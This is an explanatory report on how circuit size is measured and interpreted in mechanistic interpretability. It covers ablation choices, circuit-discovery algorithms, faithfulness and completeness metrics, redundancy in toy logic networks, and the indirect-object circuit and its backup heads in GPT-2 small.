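# What the size of a neural network circuit shows: dedicated machinery, redundancy or shared parts

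## What a circuit is and what its size counts

A circuit is a part of a neural network that still produces a chosen behaviour after researchers switch off or scramble everything else. The term is used in mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to work out what computations a trained network performs and which parts perform them. Most of this work concerns transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. Researchers pick a narrow task, such as finishing a sentence with the right name, search the network for a small set of parts that is enough to perform it, and study those parts instead of the whole network.

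Researchers who have found circuits for several tasks compare them, and size is the easiest thing to compare. If one task's circuit has 300 connections and another's has 900, the extra 600 may be machinery dedicated to the second task, spare copies of one another, general-purpose parts that nearly every task uses, or irrelevant connections that the search failed to remove. The size also depends heavily on what researchers count and how.

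### The transformer as a graph

A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a score, called a logit, for every token that could come next. At each token position it keeps a long vector of numbers called the residual stream. Attention heads move information from one position to another, and MLP blocks, which are small feed-forward networks, transform information within a position. Each of these components reads from the residual stream and adds its output back to it, so all later components can read that output.

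This lets researchers draw the model as a graph whose nodes are the heads, the MLP blocks, the input and the final logits. Through the shared stream, each node feeds every node downstream of it (*MechRL*, 2026), and each of these connections is an edge. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model on which much of this research still relies, has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one MLP block. A head has three separate inputs: queries and keys, which determine which positions it reads from, and values, which determine what it copies. Each earlier node therefore connects to a head by three edges. That makes 31,320 edges into heads, 1,014 into MLP blocks and 157 into the logits, for a total of 32,491. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) gives the same total. A circuit is a subset of these nodes and edges.

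### Switching parts off

The best-studied task is indirect object identification (IOI), from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022). The unfinished sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" calls for the name "Mary". The usual score is the logit difference, the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", which averages 3.56 in GPT-2 small.

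To find out which parts matter, researchers pair this clean prompt with a corrupted one that keeps the sentence but removes the clue. For example, replacing the second "John" with "Sally" makes "Mary" no better an answer than "John". In activation patching, researchers run the model on both prompts, store the activations (the numbers each component outputs), and swap some of them between runs. They put a corrupted activation into the clean run to test whether the behaviour depends on that part, or a clean activation into the corrupted run to test whether that part can restore the behaviour.

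Ablation replaces a part's output to delete what the part contributes, and the result depends a lot on the replacement value. Zero ablation inserts zeros, which is crude because later components may depend on the part's average output as a constant. Mean ablation inserts that average, computed over a reference set of prompts. Resample (or interchange) ablation inserts the part's output on another input, usually the corrupted prompt. Mean and resample ablation delete only the information that varies between prompts.

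Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, show how the choice of ablation can change a circuit's size. They took a tiny transformer, compiled from a known program, that computes what share of the preceding characters are the letter x. One of its edges carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same in every prompt. Resample ablation therefore replaces the edge's value with an identical one, and the circuit can leave the edge out. Zero ablation removes the positions, so the circuit must include the edge. Neither circuit is wrong, because the choice of ablation determines whether working out positions is part of the task.

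### How a search chooses a circuit

Wang and colleagues traced their circuit by hand. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the tracing with an algorithm called ACDC. It starts with the whole graph and works backwards from the output. At each node it takes the incoming edges one at a time, replaces the edge's activation with the corrupted value, and measures how far the model's predictions move. The measure is the KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they part. If $M$ is the full model and $H$ what remains of the graph so far, ACDC deletes edge $e$ for good when

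$$D_{KL}(M \,\|\, H \setminus e) - D_{KL}(M \,\|\, H) < \tau .$$

The researcher sets the threshold $\tau$, and a higher threshold gives a smaller circuit. On the Greater-Than task, in which the model must complete "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17, ACDC kept 68 edges. The procedure is greedy, meaning that it never restores an edge it has deleted. If two edges can stand in for each other, ACDC tends to delete the one it tests first and then keep the other, because nothing is left to replace it.

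Testing edges singly is slow, so newer methods estimate all the effects together. Edge attribution patching (EAP) multiplies the change in an edge's activation by the gradient of the loss, which amounts to distance times slope. The slope at the clean prompt can mislead, however: it may be flat there although the loss changes further along. Hanna and colleagues therefore average the slope over several blends of the clean and corrupted prompts. Their method, EAP with integrated gradients or EAP-IG, gives an edge from $u$ to $v$ the score

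$$s(u,v) = (z'_u - z_u)^{\top}\, \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_{v}\, L\!\left(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\right),$$

where $z_u$ and $z'_u$ are the clean and corrupted outputs of $u$, $x$ and $x'$ are the two prompts as vectors, $L$ is the loss, and the gradient is with respect to the input of $v$. Five steps suffice in practice. The simplest selection rule keeps the $n$ edges with the largest absolute scores. Hanna and colleagues prefer to build the circuit backwards from the logits, at each step adding the highest-scoring edge that leads into a node already included, since a plain top-$n$ cut can leave edges that connect to nothing.

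Another approach learns the circuit by gradient descent. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, 2024) introduced Edge Pruning, which gives every edge a mask between 0 and 1 that blends its corrupted and clean activations. Training adjusts all the masks together while the model's weights stay fixed. It keeps the output close to the full model's, and a penalty pushes the share of deleted edges towards a target. Rounding the masks to 0 or 1 then gives the circuit. DiscoGP, a later method, also learns the circuit by gradient descent.

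EAP-IG is now the usual method for finding circuits. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) note that one of its variants has the best average result on MIB, a benchmark for interpretability methods. They use ACDC, however, on models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) applies EAP-IG to Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Llama 3.2 and GPT-2 small, and keeps the smallest circuit that recovers at least 85 percent of the behaviour. *MechRL* uses reinforcement learning to train a single pruning policy on twelve behaviours. The *CircuitKIT* toolkit (2026) covers 13 discovery algorithms and can be used to compare them.

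### Faithfulness, necessity, completeness and minimality

Let $F(S)$ be the average task score, for instance the logit difference, when only the parts in $S$ work normally and ablation has replaced the rest. $F(M)$ is then the score of the full model and $F(\varnothing)$ the score with everything ablated. The faithfulness of a circuit $C$ is the share of the behaviour that it recovers alone:

$$\text{faithfulness}(C) = \frac{F(C) - F(\varnothing)}{F(M) - F(\varnothing)} .$$

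Necessity turns the experiment round. Researchers ablate the circuit, keep everything else, and measure how much of the behaviour disappears:

$$\text{necessity}(C) = \frac{F(M) - F(M \setminus C)}{F(M) - F(\varnothing)} .$$

A circuit can score 100 percent on faithfulness and zero on necessity. Wang and colleagues describe an imaginary model with two identical sub-circuits, $C_1$ and $C_2$, that run in parallel and can each produce the answer alone. $C_1$ is perfectly faithful, but if it is deleted, $C_2$ still produces the answer and the model's output doesn't change. An account of the model that mentions only $C_1$ therefore leaves out half of the machinery.

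Completeness rules out such omissions. The circuit and the model must respond alike to damage: for every subset $K$ of the circuit,

$$\left| F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K) \right| \text{ should be small.}$$

If we remove $K = C_1$ in the example, the circuit $C_1$ has nothing left, but the model still does the task. This difference shows that the circuit is missing the other half. Real models also contain parts that can take over for others, such as the backup heads that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small. Checking every subset is impractical even for modest circuits, since 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, so researchers test a sample.

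Minimality guards against useless parts. In the plain sense, a circuit is minimal if no part can go without loss. Wang and colleagues use a more forgiving version, in which each part $v$ must matter after the removal of some other set $K$ from the circuit:

$$\text{for every } v \in C \text{ there is a } K \subseteq C \setminus \{v\} \text{ such that } \left| F(C \setminus K) - F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) \right| \text{ is large.}$$

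In the two-track model, $C_1$ alone is minimal in the plain sense. The union of $C_1$ and $C_2$ is not, but it meets the weaker definition, because every part of $C_1$ becomes indispensable once $C_2$ is removed, and vice versa. A researcher who wants the smallest faithful circuit will report one track and a researcher who wants a complete one will report both, so their circuits for the same behaviour in the same model will differ in size by a factor of two.

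### What the count depends on

A circuit's size depends most obviously on the unit counted. The IOI circuit of Wang and colleagues has 26 heads, 18 percent of the heads in GPT-2 small, but they give its size as 1.1 percent because they count each head separately at each token position. Conmy and colleagues describe the circuit as connections and count 1,041 edges, about 3 percent of the graph. Other researchers count single neurons or learned features, which are directions in the model's activations that ideally stand for one concept each, and their totals are on yet another scale.

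The same number of edges can also be a different share of different models. Bhaskar and colleagues found circuits in CodeLlama-13B, a programming model, that contain 0.04 percent of its 3.88 million edges. That is roughly 1,550 edges, which would be almost 5 percent of the edges in GPT-2 small.

Treating token positions separately changes the count more drastically. An ordinary automated search decides once whether to keep each edge and applies that decision at every position in the prompt. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) gives each component a separate node at every position, so the graph grows with the length of the prompt and a circuit can include an edge at only one position. On the Greater-Than task in GPT-2 small, these circuits were as faithful as ordinary ones with orders of magnitude fewer edges. Presumably much of the ordinary circuit's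 size came from edges repeated at positions where they did nothing.

Summing an edge's scores across positions also distorts the ranking of edges. An edge that scores +100 at one position and −100 at another totals zero and is left out, while an edge with a small effect at every position can rank above one with a large effect at a single position. On the IOI task, Haklay and colleagues compared the top 1 percent of edges with and without this cancellation. The two lists differed by 17.1 percent, while lists from different samples of prompts differed by 3.9 percent.

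A circuit's size also depends on the search method used to find it. On a version of IOI with many sentence templates, Edge Pruning found an equally faithful circuit with 2.65 times fewer edges than the next-best method's. The model and the task were the same, so well over half of the larger circuit was surplus. Misranking a single edge can also make a task seem to need a much larger circuit than it does. On subject–verb agreement ("The keys on the cabinet" should lead to "are"), Hanna and colleagues found that plain EAP's circuits were wholly unfaithful below 1,000 edges, largely because EAP had ranked one crucial edge, from the input to the first MLP block, too low.

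The required faithfulness matters just as much. Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, trained two versions of GPT-2 small further on the same text, one normally and one under adversarial attack, meaning small perturbations chosen to raise its error. Both versions solve IOI almost perfectly. EAP-IG then gave these edge counts:

| Faithfulness required | Standard model | Adversarially trained model |
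|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 | 1,000 |
| 80% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

At a threshold of 70 percent the standard model has the smaller circuit, at 85 percent the two are level, and at 95 percent the standard model needs eight times as many edges, about half of its entire graph. Elimadi tested only certain sizes, so circuits that appear level may differ slightly, and would not call anything below 85 percent a circuit. Even so, which model has the larger circuit depends on the threshold, so any claim that the standard model does should state the threshold used.

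A fair comparison therefore measures the size each circuit needs to reach the same faithfulness, or plots faithfulness against size over the whole range. Giving both tasks the same number of edges is riskier. If one task needs 100 edges but its circuit includes 1,000, the other 900 are just the next in the ranking, and they will count in any later comparison of overlap. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports faithfulness at a fixed 5 percent of edges but also includes curves across sizes, which show where each circuit's faithfulness levels off.

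Comparing circuit sizes at a fixed faithfulness score helps only if the score is measured the same way for both circuits. Miller and colleagues surveyed seven published circuit studies and found that no two had used the same ablation method. The methods differed in the units, the choice of nodes or edges, the replacement value, the token positions, the direction of the patch, and whether the experimenters ablated the circuit or its surroundings. (Bayat Makou and colleagues add another choice, whether to keep all outgoing edges of a selected node or only the selected ones.) The 26-head IOI circuit originally scored 87 percent, but under other reasonable methods it scored above 100 percent or below zero. Scores also vary widely between prompts around the average, and on a few extreme outliers the circuit recovers tens of thousands of percent of the logit difference.

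*CircuitKIT* reports a panel of checks rather than one number for this reason. A standard procedure would not settle everything either. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) held both the search method and the circuit size fixed, and the circuit with the higher faithfulness score still sometimes did worse on held-out behaviour.

### Comparing two circuits part by part

Overlap has two common measures. For circuits $A$ and $B$,

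$$\text{Jaccard}(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}, \qquad \text{containment of } A \text{ in } B = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A|} .$$

Suppose $A$ has 40 edges and $B$ has 100, and all 40 lie inside $B$. The containment of $A$ in $B$ is 100 percent, but the Jaccard overlap is only 0.40, the highest value possible for circuits of those sizes. A low Jaccard overlap between a small and a large circuit may therefore mean that they share few edges or that the large one contains the small one, and only containment distinguishes the two cases.

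Containment has the opposite weakness: large circuits contain things by accident. A circuit that holds a third of the graph will, on average, contain a third of any edge set drawn at random. In a graph of $N$ edges, the chance of exactly $k$ shared edges follows the hypergeometric distribution,

$$P(|A \cap B| = k) = \binom{|B|}{k}\binom{N-|B|}{|A|-k} \Big/ \binom{N}{|A|},$$

which Hanna and colleagues use to test whether an overlap exceeds chance. In CodeLlama, Bhaskar and colleagues compared a circuit for following written instructions with one for learning from examples in the prompt. Of the smaller circuit's edges, 62.7 percent lay in the larger one. Chance would give about 0.04 percent, so the overlap is no accident. For circuits that take up half a graph, the same 62.7 percent would be unremarkable. Beating chance is a low bar in any case, since some edges, such as the one from the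 input to the first MLP block, matter for many unrelated tasks.

Even a real overlap between two circuits does not establish that they do the same job. Hanna and colleagues tested transfer by running circuits from one task on the inputs of another. Across all pairs of tasks, the results correlated closely with circuit overlap (0.87 for overlap in nodes), but the relation did not hold in the middle of the range. The circuits for naming a capital's country ("Tirana, the capital of") and for naming a category ("diamonds, and other") had a node overlap of 0.58. The category circuit reached a faithfulness of 0.61 on capitals, while the capitals circuit reached only 0.2 on categories. The category circuit was much larger, and a large circuit has more chances to include what another task needs.

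Containment is also asymmetric, but it did not fix the prediction because it made some unrelated tasks look too similar. Even within a single task, one EAP circuit contained at least 90 percent of the nodes in the hand-traced IOI circuit but had a faithfulness of zero. Hanna and colleagues conclude that anyone comparing mechanisms should measure faithfulness across tasks, and their results indicate that overlap is a poor substitute.

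### Four readings of a larger circuit

If one task still has a larger circuit than another in a fair comparison, the extra parts may be dedicated to that task, redundant with one another, or shared with many tasks. They may also be left over from the search, kept because of the method, the threshold or the sample of prompts. These explanations imply different results when researchers remove the extra parts or run the circuits on other inputs.

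| The extra parts are | Effect of removing them from the full network | Result of transfer tests |
|---|---|---|
| Dedicated | This task suffers and others do not | The smaller circuit fails on this task; the extra parts do not help on others |
| Redundant | Little changes until their stand-ins go too | Circuits with different copies work on each other's inputs |
| Shared | Many tasks suffer | The extra parts also help in the circuits of other tasks |
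| Search leftovers | Little changes, whether they go singly or together | The task runs about as well without them; a repeated search returns different ones |

Researchers have to remove parts from the full network, because in an isolated circuit a redundant part can look indispensable only because its substitute has already been switched off. Redundant parts and leftovers are the easiest to confuse, since removing either kind one at a time does almost no harm. Removing them in groups shows which is which, as long as the group includes the substitutes. Removing redundant parts together does far more harm than the sum of the separate losses, while removing leftovers together still makes no difference. More than one reading can also apply to the same circuit, since a few edges may be dedicated while the rest of the surplus is shared or accidental, so researchers have to test groups of parts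 as well as the whole circuit.

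## Small logic networks in which every circuit can be listed

In a very small network researchers can try every possible removal, so the result doesn't depend on shortcuts in the search. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, built three such networks from a one-layer transformer with two attention heads, $A_1$ and $A_2$. Each head outputs a constant, and a final unit turns the sum of the two, $x$, into the network's output:

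$$\text{AND: } \max(0,\,x-1) \qquad \text{OR: } 1-\max(0,\,1-x) \qquad \text{ADDER: } \max(0,\,x)$$

Both heads output 1, except that $A_2$ outputs 1.5 in the ADDER network. Removing a head sets its output to zero. In the corrupted run, both heads and the network output zero.

| Gate | Output with both heads | Loss without $A_1$ | Loss without $A_2$ | Loss without both | Gain from restoring only $A_1$ | Gain from restoring only $A_2$ |
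|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| OR | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| ADDER | 2.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 1 | 1.5 |

The AND gate needs both heads, so removing either one causes the full loss. The OR gate needs only one, so removing a head causes no loss unless the other is already gone. In the ADDER gate, each head contributes a fixed amount, regardless of the other. Comparing the loss from removing both heads with the sum of the two single losses distinguishes the gates. The joint loss is smaller than the sum for AND (1 against 2), larger for OR (1 against 0) and equal for ADDER.

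Restoring heads one at a time gives the same information. If $f(a_1,a_2)$ is the output with each head on (1) or off (0), then

$$f(1,0)-f(0,0) = \big[f(1,1)-f(0,0)\big]-\big[f(1,1)-f(1,0)\big],$$

so the gain from restoring $A_1$ alone is the joint loss minus the loss from removing $A_2$. With more parts, restoring a single one is equivalent to comparing the removal of everything with the removal of everything else. This matters in practice because restoring each of $N$ parts takes only $N$ tests, against $2^N$ for removing every group.

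### What a search keeps

Noising puts corrupted values into a clean run, and denoising puts clean values into a corrupted run. Most search methods use noising. On the OR network, ACDC deletes the head it tests first and keeps the other, as it does with any two components that can substitute for each other. On the AND and ADDER networks, it keeps both heads, whichever it tests first.

Edge Pruning also keeps one head of the OR gate, because keeping a second would add to the size penalty without improving the output. Which head it keeps depends on the starting values of the masks. Plain EAP misses both heads, because the OR formula has zero slope at the clean run, where $x=2$, so each head scores zero. EAP-IG should do better. With five steps, the OR slope is 1 at two points and 0 at three, which gives each head an average score of 0.4. Chen and colleagues tested only plain EAP, so only this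 calculation supports the advantage of EAP-IG.

Denoising has the opposite weakness. With denoising, all three methods find the whole OR and ADDER gates, but ACDC and Edge Pruning keep only one head of the AND gate, and EAP keeps neither head.

Comparing circuits can be badly misleading when a method recovers only part of an OR gate. Two ACDC runs on the same OR network and task may return $\{A_1\}$ and $\{A_2\}$. These circuits are equally small and faithful, but their Jaccard overlap is zero. Size can also vary if the alternatives differ in length. If one route is a single edge and the other is a chain of three, a greedy search that tests the single edge first will delete it and keep the chain.

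The smallest circuit also depends on the criterion, as Chen and colleagues show for gates that feed the output directly. A faithful circuit needs both edges of each AND gate, every ADDER edge and one edge of each OR gate. A circuit whose removal does the most harm needs both edges of each OR gate and every ADDER edge, but only one edge of each AND gate, because cutting one input disables the gate. Chen and colleagues call this second property completeness, but it corresponds to what this report calls necessity.

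In deeper networks the two counts can differ more. If an AND gate and an OR gate both feed a final ADDER, the network has six edges. A faithful circuit needs five of them, but cutting only the ADDER's two inputs destroys the whole output.

### Sorting the edges of GPT-2 small

Chen and colleagues use the contrast between noising and denoising to label edges in real models. They run a search twice, once with each kind of intervention, and aim for two circuits of about the same size. They label an edge AND if only the noising search keeps it, OR if only the denoising search keeps it, and ADDER if both do. The sizes have to match because a much larger noising circuit would contain many ADDER edges that the denoising circuit had no room for, and these would be mislabelled as AND edges.

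A combined search accounts for both effects in one circuit. In ACDC, the search adds the two changes in KL divergence before comparing the sum with the threshold, and in EAP it adds the two gradient estimates. For Edge Pruning, Chen and colleagues trained the noising and denoising masks separately and then averaged them, because the two goals interfere when trained together. The combined search takes at most about twice as long as an ordinary one.

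On the IOI task in GPT-2 small, the labelled edges responded to removal much like the toy gates. Chen and colleagues measured how strongly a receiving component affected the output, in KL divergence, with two of its incoming edges intact and then with one or both removed. For AND edges, the effect fell from 0.50 to 0.02 or 0.04 after a single removal. For OR edges, it fell only from 0.28 to 0.27 after a single removal, but reached zero when both edges were removed. For ADDER edges, it fell from 0.65 to 0.32 or 0.36 after a single removal. The labels already encode part of what the single removals show, so the joint removals are better evidence. Most OR edges into a component also came from heads with the same function, as expected of substitutes such as the backup heads in the IOI circuit.

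The proportions of the three types depended heavily on the search method. In IOI circuits of 1,000 edges, Edge Pruning found 605 ADDER edges, 222 AND edges and 173 OR edges, while EAP found 433, 321 and 246. ACDC's circuit was more even, with between 259 and 429 edges of each type. Chen and colleagues explain that Edge Pruning judges edges by their individual effects, so edges in an AND or OR gate, which share the effect of the whole gate, are more likely to be left out. The labelling method also forces the numbers of AND and OR edges to be equal if the noising and denoising circuits are the same size, whatever the model does. These figures are therefore weak evidence about how much redundancy GPT-2 small contains.

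Stronger evidence comes from deleting the circuits from the full model. The table gives the model's accuracy on IOI after each deletion, first of a circuit found by noising alone and then of one of the same size found by the combined search. Lower accuracy means the circuit included more of what the task needs.

| Edges in the circuit | ACDC | EAP | Edge Pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.73 → 0.63 | 0.74 → 0.51 | 0.76 → 0.66 |
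| 1,000 | 0.40 → 0.33 | 0.39 → 0.26 | 0.32 → 0.26 |
| 5,000 | 0.26 → 0.21 | 0.29 → 0.09 | 0.21 → 0.11 |

EAP improves most, which is consistent with its failure to find any OR edges in the toy network. Much of the improvement comes from denoising. Used alone, denoising lowers EAP's 1,000-edge figure to 0.29, but the resulting circuits are less faithful. The combined search avoids this loss of faithfulness, but its circuits are not much more faithful than ordinary ones, except with EAP. For this reason, Chen and colleagues describe the paper's contribution as mainly theoretical in an earlier version.

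The combined search also made circuits more repeatable. Chen and colleagues extracted 30 circuits with different random seeds and counted the edges in which each pair differed. At 1,000 edges on IOI, Edge Pruning's noising circuits differed from one another by about 90 more edges than its combined circuits did. The gap was 22 edges for ACDC and 5 for EAP, which doesn't pick among OR edges at random because it misses them all. Some edges that vary between runs are therefore substitutes for one another rather than artifacts of the search, and a researcher who discards every unstable edge will discard real redundancy.

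### Counting every circuit for XOR

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the three gate types don't cover every way in which parts can combine. An XOR gate, for example, outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is on. Removing either input when both are on changes the output from 0 to 1, and so does restoring either when both are off. Both searches would therefore keep both edges, and the method would label them ADDER, even though removing the two together leaves the output at 0.

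In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) also used XOR as their main example when they asked whether a behaviour has only one circuit. They trained an MLP with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, then listed every possible circuit and ran each one with all other neurons and connections deleted. One MLP trained this way had 85 circuits that made no errors.

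They then tried to interpret each circuit by assigning every neuron a logic gate consistent with its responses. The 85 circuits had an average of 535.8 valid interpretations each, 45,543 in total. There are so many because a neuron's activation is a number, and its logic gate can depend on the cut-off above which it counts as "on". In another XOR network, which had 59 error-free circuits, a cut-off of −0.003 made one neuron a NAND gate (off only when both inputs are on), while a cut-off of 0.321 made it a NOR gate (on only when both inputs are off). That neuron's circuit had 24 valid interpretations, and its size was the same under all of them.

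As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations per network rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. These counts are lower bounds because Méloux and colleagues tested only circuits that left out more than 30 percent of the network. They also started with a logical formula and looked for neurons that carry out its steps. In this search, the median number of matches rose from 8 to 3,700.

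Some of the 85 circuits may implement the same mechanism. Méloux and colleagues counted every error-free circuit of any size, so adding an idle neuron to one circuit creates another. Their criterion was also weak, because a circuit only had to give the right answers by itself, and they did not test the network without it. Even so, preferring the sparsest circuit left more than one explanation in their experiments.

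Spare capacity seems to account for part of the variety. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks of the same hidden size to compute several gates at once, the number of explanations fell as they added tasks, up to four. Adding noise to the training inputs reduced the average number of error-free circuits from 52.3 to 28.6, though each circuit then had more interpretations. Training to a lower error barely changed the number of circuits. Even untrained networks that happened to compute a gate had several explanations, so the ambiguity doesn't come from training alone.

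Listing every circuit soon becomes impossible as networks grow, but Méloux and colleagues could check part of a larger network. They trained an MLP to tell handwritten zeros from ones and examined only its small final layers, which contained 3,209 valid circuits. If the earlier layers contain a valid circuit, each of the 3,209 can complete it, so the whole network has at least 3,209 valid circuits. In language models, researchers have to look for alternative circuits by varying how they search.

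### Nested circuits that pass every test

Adding completeness and minimality to the requirements does not guarantee a single circuit either. Niels and Iván, two researchers in the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars programme, demonstrate this in *An Evaluation of Circuit Evaluation Metrics* with a network of three nodes. Node $A$ performs the task alone. The other two always output −1 and +1, and the network adds all three outputs together. The constants cancel, but if only one of them is present the answer is wrong. Using zero ablation and the definitions of Wang and colleagues, they obtain:

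| Circuit | Score | Faithful | Complete | Minimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $A$, −1, +1 | 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| $A$, −1 | 0 | no | no | yes |
| $A$ | 1 | yes | yes | yes |

The full network passes all three tests, and so does $A$ alone, which is a third of its size. The full network counts as minimal because removing any single node ruins the score. The two constants do nothing, but this is visible only when both are removed together.

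In the middle row, the circuit of $A$ and −1 is incomplete, but deleting −1 makes it complete. The formal test for completeness includes the case where nothing is removed, so an unfaithful circuit automatically fails. A circuit can therefore be incomplete because it lacks something useful or because it contains something harmful. The same circuit counts as minimal even though it works better without −1, because the minimality score counts any large change, including an improvement.

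Whether the full network counts as minimal also depends on how finely it is divided into nodes. If a researcher treats the two constants as one node, removing that node has no effect, so the network is no longer minimal. Splitting the node in two makes the network minimal again, although the computation is the same. Here the finer division makes unnecessary parts harder to find, though it would normally make them easier to find.

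Niels and Iván suggest testing minimality for every group of nodes, not just single nodes. This works well in their examples. The pair of constants fails the test because removing it never changes the score, whatever else is missing. A node and its backup both pass, since each matters once the other is removed. The drawback is the number of groups to test. Resample ablation would also expose the constants, because it leaves fixed values unchanged. It would not help with two nodes whose outputs vary from prompt to prompt but always cancel, because when only one is resampled, they no longer cancel.

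"The minimal circuit" can therefore mean several things. A circuit may be much larger than the smallest one that passes the same tests, even if removing any single part would make it fail. The smallest size is a definite number once a researcher has fixed the units, the ablation and the required score, although a practical search may miss every circuit of that size. Whether a particular part belongs to the circuit is less definite, because several circuits may share the smallest size but contain different parts. Overlap between circuits therefore also depends on which of these the search happened to find.

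### Can interventions choose between rivals?

The blog series *Which Circuit Is It?* tried to settle such a choice in an XOR network with two hidden layers of two neurons each. Its second post, *How Far Can Observation Take Us?*, lists every circuit and finds several sets of neurons that answer all four inputs correctly. Many of these sets do not contain one another, so idle extra neurons cannot explain all the differences. Several sets of connections also work within a single set of neurons, and two of them have the same number of connections, so picking the smallest circuit does not decide between them.

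Testing the circuits on unusual inputs didn't settle the question either. The two leading candidates, numbered 34 and 44, remained hard to tell apart when the experimenters added noise to the inputs or scaled them up, for example from (0, 1) to (0, 10). In a version of the network trained almost without noise, circuit 44 performed better on noisy inputs and circuit 47 on scaled ones.

The experimenters then changed activations inside the network. Circuit 34 followed the full network slightly more closely than circuit 44 did when they varied the neurons shared by the circuit and the full network, keeping activations within their normal range. Extreme values were less informative. Most candidates passed when extreme values inside the circuits pushed the neurons to the limit of their response. Extreme values in neurons outside the circuits changed the full network's output so much that every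 candidate failed.

*Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, the fourth post, gave a clearer result. It treats the circuit as one block and the rest of the network as another. Transplanting the circuit's activations between clean and corrupted runs tests whether the circuit is sufficient and necessary, and several candidates had perfect scores on both. Transplanting the rest of the network's activations tests whether they can restore the answer without the circuit or disrupt the answer despite it. Circuit 34 alone had the best scores on these two tests.

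However, all the leading versions of circuit 34 scored the same despite having different connections, including some versions that did not contain one another. On four inputs to one small network, the tests therefore favoured one set of neurons but could not determine which connections between them belong to the circuit.

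## The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small and its backup heads

GPT-2 small is far too large for anyone to list all its circuits. In 2022, while tracing one of them, the IOI circuit, Wang and colleagues found the first known case of heads standing in for one another in a language model. To their knowledge, nobody had yet reverse-engineered a natural behaviour of a language model end to end on this scale.

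Researchers now use the circuit mainly as a test case for new methods. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), for example, uses the task to study why GPT-2 small gets some prompts wrong, partly because the results can be compared with earlier work on the circuit. The circuit is so well known that language models can describe it from memory. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) quotes a GPT-5 answer that lists the main types of head but wrongly credits Anthropic with the discovery. An AI agent that seems to rediscover the circuit may therefore just be recalling it from its training data.

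### From a repeated name to an answer

Wang and colleagues filled 15 sentence templates with random names, places and objects to make prompts. The model has to find the names in a prompt, discard the one that occurs twice and output the other. For example, the correct next word after "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" is "Mary". GPT-2 small scored the right name above the wrong one on 99.3 percent of 100,000 prompts.

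Wang and colleagues traced the circuit backwards from the output with path patching. This technique replaces a head's output with the output it produces on a prompt with three unrelated names, but only along a chosen path, such as the direct one from the head to the logits. This separates a head's direct effect on the answer from its effect through later heads. They first found the heads that write the answer, then the heads that feed those, and so on back to the first layer. They sorted the resulting 26 heads into seven classes. (The abstract of the conference version gives 28.) In the table, 9.6 means head 6 in layer 9, with both counts starting at zero.

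| Class | Heads | Role in the sample sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy information about the first "John" to the next word, "went" |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Link the second "John" to the first |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Make the same link by way of "went" |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Copy "Mary" to the output |
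| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Lower the score of "Mary" |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Raise the score of "Mary" once the name movers are gone |

At the second "John", the duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John", and the induction heads attend to "went", where the previous-token heads have recorded that the preceding word was "John". Both classes mark "John" as a repeated name and record where it first occurred. At the last word, "to", the S-inhibition heads copy this information from the second "John" into the name movers' queries, which determine where those heads attend. The name movers then attend mostly to "Mary" and copy that name to the output.

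The S-inhibition heads pass on two signals, the position of the first "John" and the name itself. To separate them, Wang and colleagues ran altered prompts and inserted the S-inhibition outputs from these into the original run. The resulting logit difference was close to

$$2.31\,P + 0.99\,T,$$

where $P$ is 1 if the position signal is correct and −1 if it points to the other name, and $T$ is 1 for the correct name, 0 for an unrelated one and −1 for the other name in the sentence. Position therefore counts more than twice as much as the name.

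The negative name movers also copy names, but with the opposite sign, so they lower the score of the right answer. Wang and colleagues speculate that this hedging protects the model from high loss when it is overconfident. The circuit contains only attention heads because Wang and colleagues left all the MLP blocks running. Switching off every MLP block after the first lowered the logit difference to −1.1, so the model preferred the wrong name. The count of 26 heads therefore leaves out MLP blocks that the task needs.

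### Removing the name movers

Since most classes contained several heads with similar functions, Wang and colleagues checked whether they had missed any copies. They mean-ablated all three name movers in the full model. These heads had the largest positive direct effects on the answer, yet the logit difference fell by only 5 percent. When the researchers repeated path patching on the ablated model, heads that had contributed little before were the main contributors. Eight of them had an effect above 2 percent and did not belong to another class, so the researchers added them to the circuit as backup name movers.

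The paper describes the 2 percent cut-off as arbitrary. The eight heads behaved differently from one another before the damage. Four closely resembled name movers, two attended equally to both names, one attended more to the first "John", and one tracked the second.

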